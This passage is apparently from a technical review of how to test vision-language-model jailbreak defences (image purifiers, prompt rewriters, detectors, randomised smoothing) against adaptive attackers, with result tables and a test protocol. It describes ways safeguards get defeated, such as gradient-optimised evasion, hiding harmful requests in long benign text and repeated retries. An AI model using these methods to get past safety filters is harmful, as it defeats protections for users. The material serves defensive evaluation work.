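DiffPure added 3.94 seconds per request, or about 109 hours of processing for 100,000 requests. Skipping requests without an image would reduce that total. An operator can also run the image cleaner and the text filter at the same time, so that the user waits only for the slower one:

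$$t_{\text{added}} = \max(t_{\text{image}}, t_{\text{text}})$$

BlueSuffix could work this way because its purifier does not need the rewritten prompt. JailGuard could not hide its delay like this because it has to compare the model's answers. ECSO's delay varies because it produces a second answer for only some requests. An average would hide the longer waits, so the operator should also record the time within which 95% of requests finish.

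Accuracy and time figures need to come from the same configuration. On an H100 processor, Lin and colleagues' four-step purifier took 0.29 seconds for one pass over a shop page shrunk to 256 by 256 pixels, and 1.05 seconds at full resolution. The faster version lowered accuracy on clean pages by 16.5 points, and the slower one by 3.0 points. Both losses are for decisions that combined four purification passes, so the full-resolution version needed about 4.2 seconds of purification per page, plus four runs of the VLM.

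## Testing against an attacker who knows the defence

Researchers often test a defence with a fixed set of attacks that existed before the defence did. This is a useful first test because many attackers copy what they find online. But it gives little evidence of how well the defence would stop an adaptive attack, in which the attacker studies the defence and keeps changing the input until it gets through. A small change can be enough, as when one simple edit to the prompt raised GhostPrompt's success rate under a perplexity filter from 12.7% to 45.9%.

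Adaptive attacks broke most of the published language-model defences that researchers re-evaluated. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports success rates above 90% in most cases where the original papers had reported rates near zero. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) describes another re-evaluation, in which attacks succeeded more than half the time against each of the eight defences.

Some defences do withstand an attacker that adapts to them. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine configurations against an automated attacker that learned from its failures over hundreds of rounds. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed, but a separate program that checked the model's answers let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. This result probably does not extend to jailbreaks, because a program can search an answer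 for a known secret much more easily than it can recognise harmful advice.

### How much protection an informed attacker removes

Lin and colleagues measured the difference on their web-shop pages, again with changes of up to 64 steps to one product photo. They first used attacks prepared without knowledge of the defence, then optimised new attacks for each page and each defence. The table shows the agent's accuracy on 60 attacked pages.

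| Defence | Accuracy lost on clean pages | Attacker does not know the defence | Attacker knows the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divide-and-Conquer | 3.0 points | 87.5% | 57.5% |
| Divide-and-Conquer with more noise | 5.3 points | 89.2% | 80.8% |
| Diffusion at a fixed noise level of 0.2 | 4.0 points | 85.0% | 50.8% |
| JPEG at quality 60 | 3.0 points | 40.0% | 8.3% |
| Random noise | 3.4 points | 39.6% | 12.1% |

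The two versions of Divide-and-Conquer worked about equally well against an attacker who did not know them, but differed by 23 points against one who did. An operator who tested only the prepared attacks would probably have chosen the weaker version, because it uses less noise and so harms clean pages less.

The accuracies in the last column are upper limits, since a better attack could lower them. This matters most for the diffusion purifiers, which are harder to attack effectively. The extra noise may appear to help partly because it makes the attacker's search harder. If so, a more thorough search would reduce the apparent benefit.

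Attackers can also adapt without knowing the exact settings. In a test on questions about text in photographs, Lin and colleagues first used attacks that could survive JPEG compression at quality 60 or above. When the defender compressed images at quality 20, the model's accuracy was 66.9%. It fell to 57.1% when they added one attack prepared for qualities down to 10. The earlier accuracy was higher partly because the defender had chosen a setting the attacker hadn't prepared for.

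### When a failed attack makes a defence look strong

Automated attacks usually rely on gradients, but some defences include a step that provides no useful gradient, such as the rounding in JPEG compression or a prompt rewriter that runs on another company's servers. The attack may then fail even if some input would defeat the defence. Randomness in a defence causes a similar problem, because a change that helps the attacker under one random draw may not help under the next.

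*Keep It Real* (2025) attacked an image classifier protected by a diffusion purifier and measured 69% accuracy, higher than without the attack. The attack had failed to find useful gradients, so this result was not evidence of security. In a fuller test of a weaker purifier, which used only nine diffusion steps, average accuracy fell to 28.1%. That test took two days on two A100 processors.

A test can also favour one kind of defence over another. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) found that a common shortcut for estimating gradients works reasonably well for blur and JPEG but much less well for diffusion purifiers, which change the image more. If researchers use this shortcut for every defence, they will probably overestimate the advantage of diffusion purifiers. Evidence suggests that diffusion purification can keep some of its protection under adaptive attack,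 but *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (2026) notes that stronger attacks can remove a substantial part of it.

Lin and colleagues' protocol includes two checks for failures in the attacker's search. One continues the attack for three times as many steps to see whether accuracy is still falling. The other allows larger changes to the image. If accuracy rises when the attacker has more freedom, the search is probably failing.

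### Averaging over the defence's randomness

A random defence may block an input once and let the same input through the next time. The evaluator therefore has to measure how often an input succeeds over many random draws, and look for the input with the highest average:

$$R(x) = \max_{x' \in \mathcal{A}(x)} \mathbb{E}_{r}\big[J(F(D_r(x')))\big]$$

Here $\mathcal{A}(x)$ is the set of altered versions of the input $x$ that the attacker may submit, $D_r$ is the defence with random draw $r$, $F$ is the VLM, and $J$ is 1 if the attack succeeds and 0 if it fails. The evaluator should calculate the final score with draws that the attack did not use, because the attack may have found an input that works only for the draws it used.

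*SmoothShift* (Chen, Ouyang and Wu, 2026) tests a defence that smooths each picture slightly and then shifts, rotates or rescales it at random. On questions about text in photographs, a 4-step attack cut LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy to 10.9%, and the defence raised it to 42.4%. When the attack took the random choices into account, accuracy fell below 42.4% but stayed above the accuracy without a defence. Accuracy generally fell further when the attack averaged over more random draws, so the published test may not have found the strongest attack.

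### The lesson from randomised smoothing

*Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues, August 2026) shows that an adaptive test can completely reverse a verdict. The researchers attacked the confidence scores that some systems use to decide whether to accept a VLM's answer. The attacker tried to lower the score for correct answers and raise it for wrong ones, but could change each colour value by at most 8 steps and had to leave the answer unchanged.

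The researchers then tested randomised smoothing, which averages a model's results over copies of an input with random noise added. They scored the defence by how often a correct answer received higher confidence than a wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and a score near 0 means that wrong answers almost always received higher confidence. GQA and POPE are collections of questions about pictures.

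| Model and questions | Smoothing noise | No attack | Attack prepared without smoothing | Attack adapted to smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision, GQA | 0.08 | 0.836 | 0.728 | 0.176 |
| LLaVA-OneVision, GQA | 0.16 | 0.808 | 0.784 | 0.200 |
| LLaVA-OneVision, POPE | 0.08 | 0.693 | 0.513 | 0.104 |
| LLaVA-OneVision, POPE | 0.16 | 0.671 | 0.637 | 0.123 |
| InternVL3.5, GQA | 0.16 | 0.779 | 0.755 | 0.175 |

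The stronger smoothing seemed almost to solve the problem against the prepared attack, but it helped very little against the adapted one. LLaVA-OneVision's score on GQA under attack was 0.143 without smoothing and at most 0.200 with it.

Khanmohammadi and colleagues ran the adaptive test on only two of their four models, and the attacker had the weights. They attacked confidence scores, so the results do not measure how well smoothing would stop a jailbreak. However, any defence that depends on random changes could have the same weakness, including SmoothLLM, which changes random characters in the prompt. An operator should not rely on such a defence until someone has tested it with an attack that averages over those changes.

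### BlueSuffix's adaptive test

BlueSuffix, which combines an image purifier, a prompt rewriter and a learned safety suffix, reduced the success rate of most attacks to zero. The main tests assumed that attackers prepare their inputs independently of the defence. Zhao and colleagues also ran an adaptive test, which assumed an attacker who knows every component, including the trained suffix generator.

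One test ran BAP, which attacks both image and text, again on images and prompts that BlueSuffix had already cleaned. The new inputs then went through BlueSuffix before reaching LLaVA-1.5-7B. BAP's average success rate over 13 topics rose from 4.65% to 5.64%.

With 1,680 questions, chance alone could produce a difference of that size. The change also varied by topic. The success rate rose from 6.19% to 9.28% for illegal activity and from 3.08% to 7.69% for legal opinions, but fell from 7.36% to 6.13% for hate speech.

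The test supports only the conclusion that rerunning BAP on cleaned inputs hardly helps the attacker. As Zhao and colleagues describe it, the attack started from these new inputs but was not optimised to get past the purifier, the rewriter and the suffix. Starting from cleaned inputs may even have put the attacker at a disadvantage, because BlueSuffix rewrites risky prompts to make the danger easier for the VLM to recognise, and a real attacker could start from any prompt.

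Zhao and colleagues also adapted only one attack, tested it on only one model, and had trained the suffix generator on examples of that attack. They did not adapt GCG's universal suffixes or the image-only attacks, so the zero success rates for those attacks still come from fixed inputs. They call BlueSuffix highly robust to the adaptive attack but acknowledge that more advanced attacks may get around it.

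### VLMShield's more demanding test

*VLMShield* (Qi, Tang and colleagues, April 2026) tested a detector with attacks designed to evade it. The detector splits the prompt into overlapping pieces and uses CLIP to turn each piece, and the image, into a vector. It combines the text vectors, giving more weight to pieces that resemble the others, and passes the result and the image vector to a small classifier. If the classifier labels the request malicious, the VLM never receives it. At most 2.13% of the prepared attacks in any test set got past the detector, which took 0.34 seconds per request.

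For the adaptive test on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the attacker had full access to the detector. The attacks that used optimisation had two goals, to make the VLM produce harmful content and to make the detector classify the request as harmless. A weight between 0 and 1 set how much the search favoured evasion. Qi and colleagues also tried hiding harmful requests in long harmless texts. They calculated the overall success rate as

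$$\text{overall success} = \text{share that evades the detector} \times \text{share of those that produces harm}$$

| Attack | Weight on evasion | Evaded the detector | Harmful answers among these | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text and image optimised together | 0 | 1.63% | 100% | 1.63% |
| Text and image optimised together | 0.5 | 4.83% | 42.74% | 2.06% |
| Text and image optimised together | 1 | 6.02% | 12.37% | 0.74% |
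| Request hidden in the longest harmless text | – | 8.73% | 43.80% | 3.82% |

Qi and colleagues conclude that an attack must become less harmful to evade VLMShield, but they have little evidence that this is necessary. With a weight of 1, the search did not reward preserving the harmful content, so it is unsurprising that most of the answers were harmless. They also tried only three weights, and an intermediate weight might have worked better for the attacker.

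The results for hidden requests also suggest that the test did not reach the detector's limit. The overall attack success rate rose from 0.48% with the shortest harmless text to 3.82% with the longest, and was still rising at that point. The paper's introduction gives the maximum for all adaptive attacks as 1.41%, but the 3.82% in its results is the better figure to use.

Even so, this test is more informative than the one for BlueSuffix because the search tried directly to defeat the defence. It was also easier to run, because VLMShield always gives the same verdict on the same input and its classifier provides gradients. BlueSuffix combines a diffusion model, a commercial language model and a generator that can write different suffixes for the same prompt. These components make an adaptive attack harder to carry out, which also makes it harder for researchers to find out how well the defence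 works.

### What zero successes can show

Even a well-designed attack may fail in every trial if the sample is small. As with BlueSuffix's zeros, a result of no successes in 100 trials is consistent with a true success rate of up to about 3%, and none in 40 trials with a rate of up to about 7%, at 95% one-sided confidence. Showing that the rate is below 1% at the same confidence requires 299 trials without a success.

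This limit applies to a single attempt per request, whereas a real attacker can try again. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $K$ attempts is

$$P_K = 1 - (1-p)^K$$

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, point out that a 1% chance of success per attempt becomes about a 60% chance of at least one success over 90 attempts. The table applies the formula to tests with no successes. Its last column again covers single attempts, but assumes that the judge recognises only 80% of successful attacks.

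| Trials with no success | Highest rate, one attempt | Highest rate, ten attempts | Highest rate, one attempt, with an imperfect judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 7.2% | 53% | 9.0% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 26% | 3.7% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3% | 0.4% |

The figures for ten attempts assume that every request is equally vulnerable. If a few requests account for most of the risk, repeated attempts add less. Resubmitting the same input also does not help against a deterministic detector such as VLMShield, so the attacker has to vary the input. A randomised defence makes a new random draw for each submission. If it blocks an input in 90% of draws, an attacker who submits that input ten times has a 65% chance of getting it through at least once. An operator can reduce this risk by limiting how often a user may retry a rejected request.

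Nguyen and colleagues also tested the effect of repetition by sending 50 harmful requests to Llama 2-7B, an open model from 2023, without any jailbreak. None succeeded on the first attempt. After 100 attempts per request, a judge based on Qwen3-30B found at least one harmful answer for 50% of the requests, while an informal check by hand found about 42%.

The choice of judge can matter more than the number of attempts. In another experiment, the researchers translated harmful requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic and tested three open models. A program that counted any answer without a standard refusal phrase as a success measured a success rate of 96.0%. The Qwen3 judge, which checked how specific and convincing the answers were, measured 2.7%. On one model, 31 of the 50 answers selected for review had only translated the request back into English.

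The judge's false alarms also add up when it looks for one success among many answers. A judge that wrongly marks 1% of harmless answers as harmful will find at least one apparent success in 63% of sets of 100 harmless answers. Testers should therefore check a sample of its decisions by hand, including answers it marked as harmless. Nguyen and colleagues also recommend that the final judge be a different model from the one that guides the attack.

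### A test protocol

An operator can use the following procedure for a defence that combines image cleaning with text filtering.

1. State the threat model before running any attacks. Specify what the attacker can change, how many attempts are allowed and what counts as success. Record the attacker's knowledge of the VLM separately from knowledge of the defence, because someone may have the weights of an open model without knowing which purifier the operator uses. Of 65 studies that Jain and colleagues classify, 36 assume an attacker who can only submit inputs and read outputs. An operator who uses an open model should also test an attacker who has its weights.

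2. Run the same requests with no defence, with the image cleaner alone, with the text filter alone, and with both. This shows whether the second layer stops attacks that the first one misses, which the separate rates cannot reliably predict.

3. Include universal suffixes, pixel noise, typographic images and bimodal attacks. Add plain harmful requests as a baseline, with the same number of attempts. Some image attacks should come with an innocent question, because a text filter may otherwise stop the harmful prompt and hide a failure of the image cleaner.

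4. Adapt the attacks to the whole pipeline, including resizing, text extraction, the VLM and any check on its answer. An attack that defeats the purifier alone may fail at the text filter, and one adapted only to the filter may not survive the purifier. Average over random steps, and check whether the attack gets stronger with more computation or larger permitted changes. *The Attacker Moves Second* recommends including human attackers too. If a full test is too expensive, run a smaller one and treat its success rate as a lower limit on the risk.

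5. Report the number of trials, the confidence limits, and the success rate after one attempt and after several. Say which judge produced the results and how often people disagreed with it. Keep some requests and images out of the development process and use them only for the final test.

6. Put the results for ordinary inputs beside the attack results: accuracy, false refusals and added time. All of them must come from the same settings. If the operator raises the noise level or tightens a filter after an adaptive attack succeeds, both sets of tests have to be run again.
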